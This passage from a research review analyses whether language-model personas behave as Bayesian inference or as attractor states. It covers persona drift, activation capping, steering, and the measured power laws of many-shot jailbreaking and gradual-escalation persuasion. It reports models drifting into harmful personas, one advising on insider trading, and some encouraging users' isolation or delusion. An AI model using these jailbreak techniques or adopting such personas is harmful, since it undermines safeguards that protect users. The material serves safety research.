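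To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The model stayed within the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from that range in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits were associated with positions near the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience were associated with distant ones.

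The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. The researchers conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the previous position. But neither calculation included the previous position as a predictor, and they acknowledge that each message also reflects the conversation that led to it. If the conclusion is right, it counts against a Bayesian model that weights every exchange equally, and it suggests a small λ.

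Regression to the mean can look like an attractor. If the model's position depended only on the user's latest message, a reply very far from the default assistant would still tend to be followed by a closer one, just as an exceptionally hot day is usually followed by a cooler one. The average return would grow with distance even though nothing was pulling the model back. To detect a real pull, researchers would have to hold the user's messages fixed and vary only the starting position.

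In the paper's own example of an "Assistant attractor", the model returned with help from the user's questions. The user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider-trading information, which moved it far from the assistant. Asking about the broker's background moved it further away, and asking how a hobby trader should research investments moved it back. Once it had reached the usual range, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, though it had answered every earlier unethical question. People usually ask an assistant practical questions, so such questions are evidence for that persona, and with a strong prior, a few of them would be enough to bring it back.

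The researchers could also impose a pull from outside. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor under the model's position:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on it, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 10, a position of 12 doesn't change, while positions of 7 and 2 are raised to 10, by 3 and 8 respectively. The correction acts as an artificial restoring force below the floor because it grows with distance from the floor. Adding the same amount at every position would be closer to changing the prior.

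They applied the cap to a band of layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful replies, the cap cut those replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. In replayed conversations with distressed or deluded users, the capped models suggested contact with other people or expressed doubt where the originals had encouraged isolation or delusion. The axis therefore influences behaviour and doesn't merely reflect it. The size of the improvement also suggests that the uncapped models have no strong pull back towards the assistant in these contexts, or that the prompts take them outside the basin where that pull acts.

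### Drift in long conversations

Researchers first noticed persona drift, the gradual loss of a persona over a conversation, in characters assigned by a system prompt. Ko and Geiping cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. Li and colleagues attributed the drift to attention decay, in which the model attends less to the system prompt as the transcript grows.

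In the later *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. They kept the description in the system prompt for over 100 rounds, and none of the dialogues came close to filling the context window. At ten points, they branched off from the dialogue to ask standard test questions. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. Their willingness to answer harmful questions also fell towards the model's usual level.

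The models lost the character's style and knowledge faster when users brought ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, than when they interviewed the character about itself. Bayesian updating can explain this difference, because travel planning is typical work for an assistant. It is harder to explain why the models lost the character at all in the interviews, since every answer in character should have made the character more probable. That loss could come from a pull towards the assistant, or equally from forgetting, if the system prompt's influence fades faster than the increasingly weak answers in character can make up for it. The researchers also generated every reply at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely token and may favour bland wording over a character's unusual phrases.

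Restating the persona helps less than Paul's recovery suggests. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), repeating the full description during simulated conversations slowed the decline but did not stop it. The average score on one scale fell from 26.3 to 13.2 with three repetitions and from 27.5 to 7.6 with none. Instructions about specific behaviours, given when the score dropped too low, slowed the decline by 87%. Fraile Navarro's rescue succeeded in all 10 sessions, but success only required the agent to recognise the channel and speak as Paul. A prompt may therefore get the model to speak as the character immediately while much of the character's behaviour is still missing.

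The default assistant can drift too, even during coding work, which should suit it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with coding agents for *ContextEcho*. They copied each session at many points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded it so that the question could not affect the session. A model that would normally deny having a favourite programming language might answer "Python". For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. They tested one session on 23 models, and 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like manner in the session than after the filler, on a scale from 0 to 3.

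The models still identified themselves as AI assistants, so the change affected their manner and stated preferences more than their identity. The average size of the change across all 57 sessions is uncertain because AI judges from different model families disagreed even about its direction. Differences between models were more consistent. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted strongly, while GPT-6 hardly drifted.

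In the full set of sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. This is hard to reconcile with evidence that keeps accumulating, but it fits a model that gives older evidence less weight. With a λ of 0.8, a steady stream of equally strong evidence produces 89% of its eventual effect within ten turns, after which the log-odds barely change. Text from unrelated sessions caused a similar shift, so the cause is probably agentic work in general rather than the history of one session.

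The assistant's usual manner did not come back by itself while the work continued. Coding agents replace older parts of the transcript with a summary when the context fills up, but this changed the score by only −0.03 on average over 169 occasions. Inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens, which reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it how to format a command, returned nearly every model to the top of the scale. Because that reminder included instructions that directly applied to the test questions, the result shows how easily text can bring the assistant back. It remains unclear whether the model would have returned if the coding had stopped and the user had moved on to neutral conversation.

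## Why a persona gives way suddenly under growing pressure

A user who pushes a chat model away from its persona a little harder at each turn may see almost no change for ten turns and a different character by the twelfth. This can happen in two ways. On the Bayesian account, evidence for a rival persona builds up smoothly, but its probability stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. On the attractor account, the current persona is a stable state that growing pressure weakens until it disappears. Easing the pressure then won't bring the persona back.

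### A smooth sum and a sudden switch

Evidence adds to the log-odds L of a persona, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns log-odds into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

L is a natural logarithm, so 3 units correspond to odds of about 20 to 1. As in the earlier example of the assistant and its rival, a step of a given size in log-odds changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%.

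Raising a rival persona's probability from 10% to 90% always takes 4.4 units of evidence. For the current persona to give way within two turns, each turn has to supply 2.2 units, which multiplies the rival's odds by 9. If the ten earlier turns had been just as strong and the rival was still at only 10%, it must have started with odds of about 1 to 31 billion, and such a low prior is hard to justify. But a user who pushes harder each turn supplies more evidence each turn, so the starting odds need not be that low. If turn n adds 0.2n units, a rival with starting odds of 1 to 540,000 reaches 10% after turn 10 and 92% after turn 12.

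Sampling can make the switch even more sudden. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable answer, so a one-word answer changes completely when the alternative's probability rises from 49% to 51%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so the same change in probabilities takes half as much evidence as at a temperature of 1.

### Five personas and up to 128 examples

Bigelow and colleagues measured this curve for five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each shot was a question about whether the model would say a given statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants, followed by the persona's answer. That answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona by always agreeing. The researchers put up to 128 shots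 in the context of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability of the persona's answer to one more question. For each number of shots, they averaged this probability over 100 random sequences.

They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations to make it more or less like the persona. One formula covers both interventions:

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of shots, m is the steering strength, and b is the prior log-odds. The constant a sets the effect of each unit of steering, γ scales the effect of the shots, and α sets how quickly the effect of each further shot shrinks. If α is 0, every shot adds the same amount, as independent evidence should. Bigelow and colleagues let α vary because earlier work had found that the effect of extra shots shrinks as a power law.

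The crossover point is the number of shots at which the log-odds reach zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots. Without steering, the crossover is at (6 / 1.5)² = 16 shots. Steering that adds 3 units towards the persona moves the crossover to (3 / 1.5)² = 4 shots.

| Shots | Probability of the persona, no steering | With steering worth 3 units |
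|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 29% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 8 | 15% | 78% |
| 16 | 50% | 95% |
| 32 | 92% | 99.6% |

The switch in the middle column is fairly gradual when plotted against the number of shots, rising from 10% at about 6 shots to 90% at about 30. It looks steeper on the usual plot, where each step along the axis doubles the number of shots.

### Steering as a change of prior

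To make the steering vector, the researchers recorded the model's activations at one layer after the persona's answer and after the opposite answer, and subtracted one average from the other. They assume that the network represents its belief in the persona along this direction, and that the log-odds rise in proportion to the distance along it. Adding m copies of the vector then changes the log-odds by a·m, regardless of the context.

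A prior also shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every context, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior and shots as evidence.

A testable consequence of this description is that steering should shift the whole curve sideways without changing its shape, provided the horizontal axis is N^(1−α). In the example, steering 3 units against the persona would move the crossover to 36 shots. The crossovers at 4, 16 and 36 shots are unevenly spaced, but their square roots, 2, 4 and 6, are evenly spaced. The same change in steering is therefore equivalent to 12 shots between the first two crossovers and 20 between the last two.

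Calling a constant shift in the log-odds a change in the "prior" goes slightly beyond what the arithmetic supports. A fixed sentence added to every prompt might also shift the log-odds by a constant, and most people would call that sentence evidence. The experiment supports the claim that the two effects are additive, but it doesn't show that the network stores a prior or where it would be stored.

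### How well the formula predicts

For each persona, the researchers used a formula with four fitted parameters to describe 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of shots. They left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing averages.

| Model | Correlation, all held-out probabilities | Correlation, crossover points |
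|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also reached a correlation of 0.98 on the held-out probabilities, though it adopted the personas after far fewer shots. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that were already likely under the model, such as an interest in science.

This is the best quantitative result the Bayesian account has on personas, and it fits a lot of data with only four numbers. The crossover figures are stronger evidence than the others, because many of the probabilities lie on a long plateau near 100%, and any curve that flattens in about the right place will correlate well with them.

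The researchers held out some steering strengths when fitting the formula, but they never held out numbers of shots. When they predicted the effect of 128 shots at a new steering strength, they had already fitted the formula to results from 128 shots at neighbouring strengths. The test therefore doesn't show whether results from 10 and 20 shots can predict the effect of 200.

Averaging also hides how suddenly each sequence changes. If each of the 100 sequences jumped from 0% to 100% at a different number of shots, their average would still be a smooth S. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages better than raw data, so it may not describe what happens in any single context.

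The formula also compares only one persona with everything else, and the test covers what a model claims about itself but not its style. The pattern does not hold under strong steering, when the probability drifts towards 50% even with many shots in the context. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

The experiment also had no generation loop, which matters more for the comparison with attractors. The researchers wrote the shots, and the model contributed only one scored answer, so a basin that forms over several turns could not have appeared. The experiment shows that a smooth sum can produce a sharp switch, but a switch in a live conversation could still have another cause.

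### How a stable persona can disappear

The toy loop in which each new reply copies the majority among three earlier ones shows what that other cause would look like. The captain's share of the replies, s, becomes 3s² − 2s³ in the next batch. Now suppose outside pressure forces a fraction p of all replies into the clerk's voice, whatever came before:

s → (1 − p)(3s² − 2s³)

| Pressure p | Captain's share once settled | Basin boundary | Part of a small disturbance left after one batch |
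|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 94% | 56% | 32% |
| 10% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| 11% | 78% | 72% | 93% |
| 12% | 0% | none | – |

As the pressure grows, the settled share falls slowly and the boundary rises. They meet at a pressure of one ninth (11.1%), and beyond that the captain's state no longer exists. Mathematicians call this kind of tipping point a saddle-node bifurcation. A reader who saw only the replies would see the captain's share slip from 100% to 78% and then collapse.

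The switch away from the captain shows hysteresis. Once he has gone, reducing the pressure to zero doesn't restore him, because there are no replies in his voice left to copy. Restoring him would require forcing more than 11.1% of replies into his voice. A sum of log-odds has no hysteresis, because the crossover is at zero in both directions.

Recovery from a small disturbance slows as pressure nears the threshold. One batch removes about two thirds of the disturbance at a pressure of 5%, but only 7% of it at a pressure of 11%. By contrast, a Bayesian predictor that gives older evidence less weight closes the same fraction of any gap in its log-odds each turn, however close it is to switching. Researchers would have to compare recovery in log-odds rather than probability, because the same change in log-odds produces a much larger change in probability near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

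Slower recovery would be good evidence for a basin boundary, but failing to find it would be only weak evidence against one. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), a mathematical study of tipping points, finds that in complex systems the warning may appear only very close to the threshold. A large enough random fluctuation can also carry a system out of a state that is still stable, as *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) explains, and sampling introduces random fluctuations at every token.

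The order of two equal and opposite pushes can decide which persona wins. Suppose there is no pressure and the captain's share starts at 60%. A push of 15 points towards the clerk takes the share below the boundary, and after three batches it has fallen to 34%. An equal push towards the captain then raises it only to 49%, which is still below the boundary, so the clerk wins. If the push towards the captain comes first, the share has risen to 99% before the second push, which lowers it only to 84%, so the captain wins.

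Order effects alone don't prove that there is a basin, since forgetting also makes order matter. But forgetting gives the most weight to the most recent push, while in this loop the first push determines the outcome.

### Tests of hysteresis and order

An experimenter can raise the pressure on a physical system and then lower it, but a user in a chat can only add more text. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) pressed four models towards wrong answers with increasing force, then told them to ignore the pressure and answer factually. The instruction often weakened the effect, but the wrong answers usually remained much more probable than in a clean context. The paper calls this "sycophancy hysteresis". However, all the earlier pressure was still in the transcript. A Bayesian would expect the same result, because one instruction would be weaker evidence than the many messages before it.

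Steering would make a cleaner test because researchers can turn it down. They could raise the steering strength during a conversation until the persona switches, then lower it until the persona switches back. Bayesian updating alone would make the persona switch back at a lower strength than the one at which it gave way, because the replies written under steering stay in the context as evidence for the rival persona. The likelihood ratios of those replies, which researchers can estimate separately, should determine the size of this lag. A much larger lag would point to an attractor basin.

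Evidence on the effect of order is mixed. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), two models did worse on tasks when the clarification came after an ambiguous version than when it came first, although the final information was equivalent. A model that favoured the latest text should have benefited from a late clarification, so this looks more like early commitment. The researchers treat the result as only a first sign and warn that order effects can overlap with a bias towards recent text. Any reply the model wrote before the clarification would also have stayed in the context and counted as evidence.

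*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) found almost no effect of order. It compared conversations in which a user's disclosures grew steadily deeper with reordered versions of the same conversations, and only 5 of 416 comparisons differed significantly. When the disclosures grew shallower instead, only 1 of 416 did. But each reordering kept the average depth, the greatest depth and the position of the deepest disclosure. The design therefore excluded a much stronger test for a basin, which would move the deepest disclosure from the end to the beginning.

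### Whether conversation history traps a model

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe models as "geometrically trapped" by their own history. They had three open models answer runs of similar questions, and marked each reply for refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user, right or wrong) or factual error. They then took the probability that a reply shows the behaviour when the previous reply did, and added the probability that a reply doesn't show it when the previous reply didn't. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference.

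The sum averaged 1.31. It was 1.57 and 1.59 for the two sets of questions that test refusal, and 1.12 and 1.13 for those on factual errors. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers didn't test on refusal, the sums ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

These numbers imply that a difference between two conversations persists from one turn to the next but mostly fades within a few turns. The amount above 1 is the fraction of the difference that survives each turn. At 0.31, 3% of the difference is left after three turns, and at 0.58, 20% is. If the conversations were in separate basins, the difference would last indefinitely. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back still had some influence, so the difference probably fades more slowly than this simple calculation suggests.

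Part of the persistence also comes from the questions. A model that refuses one question about weapons will probably refuse the next, even with no memory of the first. To remove this effect, the researchers held the question fixed and compared cases where the previous reply showed the behaviour with cases where it didn't. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities then add up to 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy, and 1.03 on both sets for factual errors. These figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, which averaged three models and used a larger pool of questions. Still, the earlier replies seem to account for less than half of the persistence in refusals.

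"Geometrically" refers to the angle between a model's average activations with and without a behaviour. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, behaviour persisted more when the angle was larger (a rank correlation of 0.78). When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the angles hardly changed but most of the persistence disappeared. So two behaviours can be far apart in the network's activations without either persisting much.

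### Whether earlier compliance acts as evidence

Gradual escalation is a persuasion technique that starts with requests a model will grant and moves towards ones it would normally refuse. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% over 126,000 conversations with three models. One possible reason escalation works is that each reply that grants a request becomes evidence that a compliant character is writing.

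On the Bayesian account, the model's earlier compliance can explain only so much of its later compliance. Granting a harmless request provides no evidence, since strict and lax assistants would both do it. Granting a borderline request is evidence for the lax assistant, but refusals in other conversations are evidence for the strict one, and the two balance out on average, as with the polite and rude personas. Anyone who looked only at the successful escalations would conclude that compliance leads to more compliance, even though the model's replies had no effect on average.

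A model's own replies influence what it does next. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed the same user messages with altered assistant replies, and the outcomes changed by more than a shorter context could explain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into a model's record of a long task. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. On the Bayesian reading, the errors are evidence that the writer is careless.

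Simple copying could also explain some of this. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), over 75% of seven models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions repeated a mistake already in the context. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models partly recovered after correctly judging an earlier draft to be wrong, but others, especially GPT-OSS-20B, still did much worse than with no draft. Recognising an error doesn't always cancel its influence, which fits poorly with the idea that a model weighs its context as evidence.

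The direction of the influence varies too. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own earlier turn and measured how this one word changed the log-odds of its next answer, to a different question about the same thing. A model might first answer whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. In 21 of 22 open models, the probability of "Yes" moved by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. (In the other, a very small one, it moved by 71.)

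Bayesian updating can explain why a "Yes" to one question sometimes makes a "No" to the next more likely. It is harder to explain why, in a version of Qwen3 4B, the direction of the effect often changed with the persona. The first answer pulled the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs when the system prompt asked the model to answer a survey as a randomly chosen adult, and in 81% when the prompt made it a helpful assistant. Perhaps a "Yes" implies different things for the two personas, but then nobody can predict the effect of an earlier answer without measuring it separately for each persona.

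Refusals show a similar split. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, first had nine commercial models refuse to rank a whole class of institutions and declare the ranking objectively correct. Jordan then made a smaller request, asking them to name a single institution as an opinion. If a refusal were simply evidence of an unhelpful character, it should have lowered compliance with the smaller request every time.

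| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request | After answering a harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy its last reply stated. A model that declined to give an objective ranking can still give an opinion under the same policy, but a refusal to write instructions also covers shorter instructions. Consistent with this, an earlier refusal lowered Opus 5's compliance by 13.3 points when the requests were for usable material such as instructions or code. A Bayesian account could include Jordan's suggestion if the model infers policies as well as general willingness. But the suggestion doesn't explain why Gemini and Opus, which were about equally willing when asked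 directly, moved in opposite directions on the same requests.

The last column is also hard to reconcile with the simple view of escalation. Answering a harmless factual question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The factual answer may have been evidence for the persona of a neutral assistant that does not share its opinions.

Earlier compliance with something closer to the final request can make a model more likely to comply. Jordan notes that in experiments by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's rate of not refusing rose from 32.7% to 65.8% after an exchange in which it appeared to have already complied. But the researchers had scripted that compliance, and inserted text can shift a Bayesian's average belief in any direction. To find out whether a model's own compliance makes it more compliant on average, they would have to let it answer the first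 request freely and count every conversation, including those in which it refused that request.

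## Why the effect of many examples follows a power law

In many-shot jailbreaking, a model becomes more likely to grant a request it should refuse as the context includes more examples of an assistant doing so. Researchers have measured how quickly this likelihood rises with the number of examples, so both accounts need to predict the shape of the curve as well as its direction.

### The measured law

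*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reported the first detailed measurements, on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the psychopathic answer nearly every time. On other tests of Claude 2.0, 5 examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently.

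A count of successes shows nothing while successes are very rare, so the researchers also measured the NLL of a further response of the same kind. Averaged over many questions, it followed this law:

average NLL = C · N^(−β) + F

N is the number of shots, and β is the exponent. F is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of shots increases, and C sets the height of the curve above that floor. If F is 0, C is 4 and β is 0.5, the NLL is 2 after 4 shots, 1 after 16 and 0.5 after 64. On a log-log plot, these points lie on a straight line. β sets the slope of the line and C sets its intercept.

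Similar curves also appeared when the base model behind Claude 2.0 answered six sets of harmless questions, which covered trivia, logic and common sense. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning.

The power law is less accurate when there are only a few shots. On the psychopathy questions, a modified version that starts flat and then bends into a power law fit the data better, though the researchers acknowledge that this may be only because it has one more parameter.

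*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) replicated the power law on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 shots, but the decline in NLL was small. For insulting replies, the reported slope implies an exponent below 0.05, so 48 shots reduced the average NLL per token by at most about 15%. Many different curves would fit a decline that small.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is uncertain whether the strongest models of 2026 follow the same law. Measuring NLL requires a model's probabilities, and Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google's models because they couldn't get those probabilities. Some newer work uses success rates instead. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to these rates and predicted held-out cases with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points.

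### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C but left β about the same. They then trained models to give harmless replies after up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. Again, C rose and β hardly changed.

Training that raises C but leaves the exponent unchanged delays the effect without preventing it, because it only multiplies the number of shots needed to reach a given NLL. If β is 0.5 and training doubles C, every level of NLL takes four times as many shots, so a level that took 50 shots now takes 200.

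Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained up to 65 harmful examples followed by an appropriate reply. The training flattened the slope substantially. On one set of harmful questions held out of training, more examples even made the harmful reply slightly less probable.

The results may disagree because the tests covered different ranges. Ackerman and Panickssery tested up to 48 shots, within the range covered by their training, while Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times the length they had trained on. A slope that is flat up to 48 shots could become steep again at 500.

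The simple sum of log-odds doesn't produce a power law, and changing the prior doesn't affect that sum as changing C would. The sum therefore doesn't justify identifying C with the prior and β with the strength of the evidence. If that identification held, ordinary safety training would make the compliant persona less probable at the start without changing what the examples imply. Training on long harmful transcripts would also teach the model that the default assistant can be the next to speak after a hundred bad replies, so those replies would no longer count against the default assistant.

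### Why constant evidence gives the wrong curve

Suppose a persona always gives a certain answer, its rival never does, and the two start with even odds. If each shot adds g units to the log-odds, the NLL of the persona's answer is:

NLL = ln(1 + e^(−gN)) ≈ e^(−gN)

Once the persona is very probable, the approximation holds and the NLL falls exponentially with the number of shots. With 0.5 units per shot, the NLL is 0.018 after 8 shots and 0.0003 after 16, so this doubling multiplies it by about 0.02. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same doubling would multiply it by 0.71.

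Adding a floor to the NLL curve doesn't produce a power law. If the persona gives the answer only 90% of the time, the NLL levels off at 0.105, but its gap above that floor still shrinks exponentially.

A low prior delays the steep fall and can hide it in a short experiment. If the log-odds start at −20 and each shot adds 0.5, going from 8 to 16 shots lowers the NLL from 16 to 12, a factor of 0.75, which is close to the power law's 0.71. Researchers who stopped there could mistake the curve for a power law. But the next doubling multiplies the NLL by 0.33, and the one after that brings it almost to zero. Anil and colleagues measured up to hundreds of shots, which is enough doublings to make the difference obvious.

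The effect of safety training is a second problem for the simple sum. If each shot adds 0.5 units, lowering the prior by 6 units means that reaching any given level takes 12 more shots. A level that took 10 shots takes 22, and one that took 50 takes 62. Anil and colleagues' result implies that safety training instead multiplies the number of shots by a constant factor, which lowering the prior in this model can't reproduce.

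### Discounting the evidence

A Bayesian can drop the assumption that every shot adds the same amount. In the crossover formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the evidence grows as γ·N^(1−α), so later shots add less than earlier ones. This discount doesn't yield a power law, however, because their formula then converts the log-odds into a probability. Once the persona is very probable, with b as the prior log-odds:

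NLL ≈ e^(−b) · e^(−γ·N^(1−α))

This is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually drops below any power law. The table uses even starting odds and compares constant evidence of 0.5 units per shot with discounted evidence totaling 1.5·√N units after N shots.

| Doubling of shots | NLL multiplied by, constant evidence | NLL multiplied by, discounted evidence | NLL multiplied by, power law with exponent 0.5 |
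|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.0000001 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

For a true power law, the log-odds would have to grow as β·ln N, because e^(−β·ln N) equals N^(−β). Each doubling of the number of shots would then add the same amount of evidence, 0.35 units for an exponent of 0.5, so the second shot would add as much as shots 101 to 200 combined. A Bayesian would need to explain why later shots add so much less evidence.

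The original justification for the discount doesn't explain the power law. Bigelow and colleagues took the discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which derives it for training, where N is the amount of training data. That derivation starts by assuming that the loss falls as a power law, so using the discount to explain a power law would be circular.

### A Bayesian curve fitted to real models

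Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for the whole curve from Bayes' rule. They treat the model as uncertain about which of several tasks produced the examples, and a task can be a persona. After N examples, the expected probability of the next one is:

p(N) = Σₘ ρₘ · Pₘ^(KN+1) / Σₘ ρₘ · Pₘ^(KN)

Here ρₘ is the prior for task m, and Pₘ is the average probability that task m gives to an example. K is an efficiency that lets each example count as more or less than one full update. If K is 0.5, two examples count as one full update.

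Suppose a persona starts at odds of 1 to 99 and gives each example a probability of 90%, while the default assistant gives it 30%. If K is 1, the probability of the next example starts at 31% and rises to 57% after 4 examples and 89% after 8, close to the 90% ceiling. With a fixed set of tasks, the gap below the ceiling eventually shrinks exponentially, so the formula is an alternative to the power law and can't explain it.

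Arora and colleagues first tested it on small networks built like GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers. They trained these networks on the kind of artificial text that Xie and colleagues had used, generated by five hidden processes. Only networks with at least three layers learned from the examples. The table gives each law's error as a fraction of the average probability. The full Bayesian version fits a separate probability for every pair of tasks. The other two set some of these probabilities equal, so they have fewer parameters.

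| Law | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error on the last 90%, fitted to the first 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, full version | 0.0278 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian, first simplified version | 0.0288 | 0.076 |
| Bayesian, second simplified version | 0.0284 | 0.047 |
| Power law | 0.0282 | 0.066 |
| Power law that starts flat | 0.0278 | 0.067 |
| Logistic curve in log N | 0.0278 | 0.067 |

The second simplified version best predicted the rest of the curve from its start, as a good explanation should. But the full version tied for the best fit and made the worst predictions, so the second version's success would be more convincing if the researchers had committed to one version beforehand. The second version's fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five processes, as they were in the training data. Recovering a known prior is better evidence for the Bayesian account than a close fit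 is.

They then fine-tuned the small networks to favour one process and suppress the others. A little supervised fine-tuning lowered the suppressed processes' priors but hardly changed what the network had learned about them, and examples in the context brought the suppressed behaviour back. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped restoring it. A different method, which trains a network to prefer one continuation over another, also worsened its predictions for the favoured process. After this training, all the laws fitted poorly, with errors of at least 0.22.

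On seven chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.164 for the power law that starts flat and 0.168 for the ordinary power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. In an earlier abstract, Arora and colleagues claimed that the Bayesian laws "exceed or match" existing ones. In a later revision, they claim only that the Bayesian law matches them, which these figures support. They also say that they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian, because other laws fit equally well.

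An exponential law and a power law can fit the same data equally well partly because these errors are measured in probability. Probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97% differ by less than two percentage points, but their NLLs differ by a factor of more than 50. The laws disagree mostly in this range near 100%, where even large differences in NLL produce only small errors in probability. A stricter comparison would fit each law to the NLL at small N and score its predictions of the NLL at large N.

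Arora and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In their fits, post-training lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but the posterior still rose to its maximum with enough examples. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' conclusion about safety training, although the two papers use different curves.

### Averaging over easy and hard questions

An average of many exponential curves can be a power law. Anil and colleagues averaged the NLL over many questions, and a model may give way much faster on some of them than on others. Suppose the NLL for each question falls as e^(−rN), and the rates r are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is then:

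∫₀¹ e^(−rN) dr = (1 − e^(−N)) / N ≈ 1/N

After 100 shots, questions with rates well above 0.01 contribute almost nothing to the average, while those with lower rates have hardly changed. These slow questions make up about 1% of the total, so the average is about 0.01. After 200 shots, only about 0.5% of the questions are still slow, and the average has halved. The average therefore follows a power law with an exponent of 1, even though each question's curve is exponential.

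The full S-shaped curve gives the same result. If every question starts at even odds, the average NLL approaches 0.82/N. If every question starts at log-odds of −6, the average NLL stays fairly flat over the first few shots and then approaches 19.6/N. The flat start resembles the modified law that Anil and colleagues found more accurate on the psychopathy questions.

This calculation also resolves the problem with safety training. Lowering the prior by 6 units raises C from 0.82 to 19.6 and leaves the exponent at 1. The lower prior still adds a fixed number of shots for each question, but that number depends on the question's rate. It is 12 at a rate of 0.5 and 600 at a rate of 0.01. Averaged over all the questions, the lower prior multiplies the number of shots needed by about 24. The simplest Bayesian updating on each question can therefore produce the higher intercept and unchanged slope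 that Anil and colleagues found.

The exponent depends on how many questions have rates near zero. If the density of rates r near zero is proportional to r^(b−1), the exponent is b. An even spread of rates gives an exponent of 1. An exponent of 0.5 requires more slow questions. For example, 10% of questions might have rates below 0.01, compared with 1% under an even spread.

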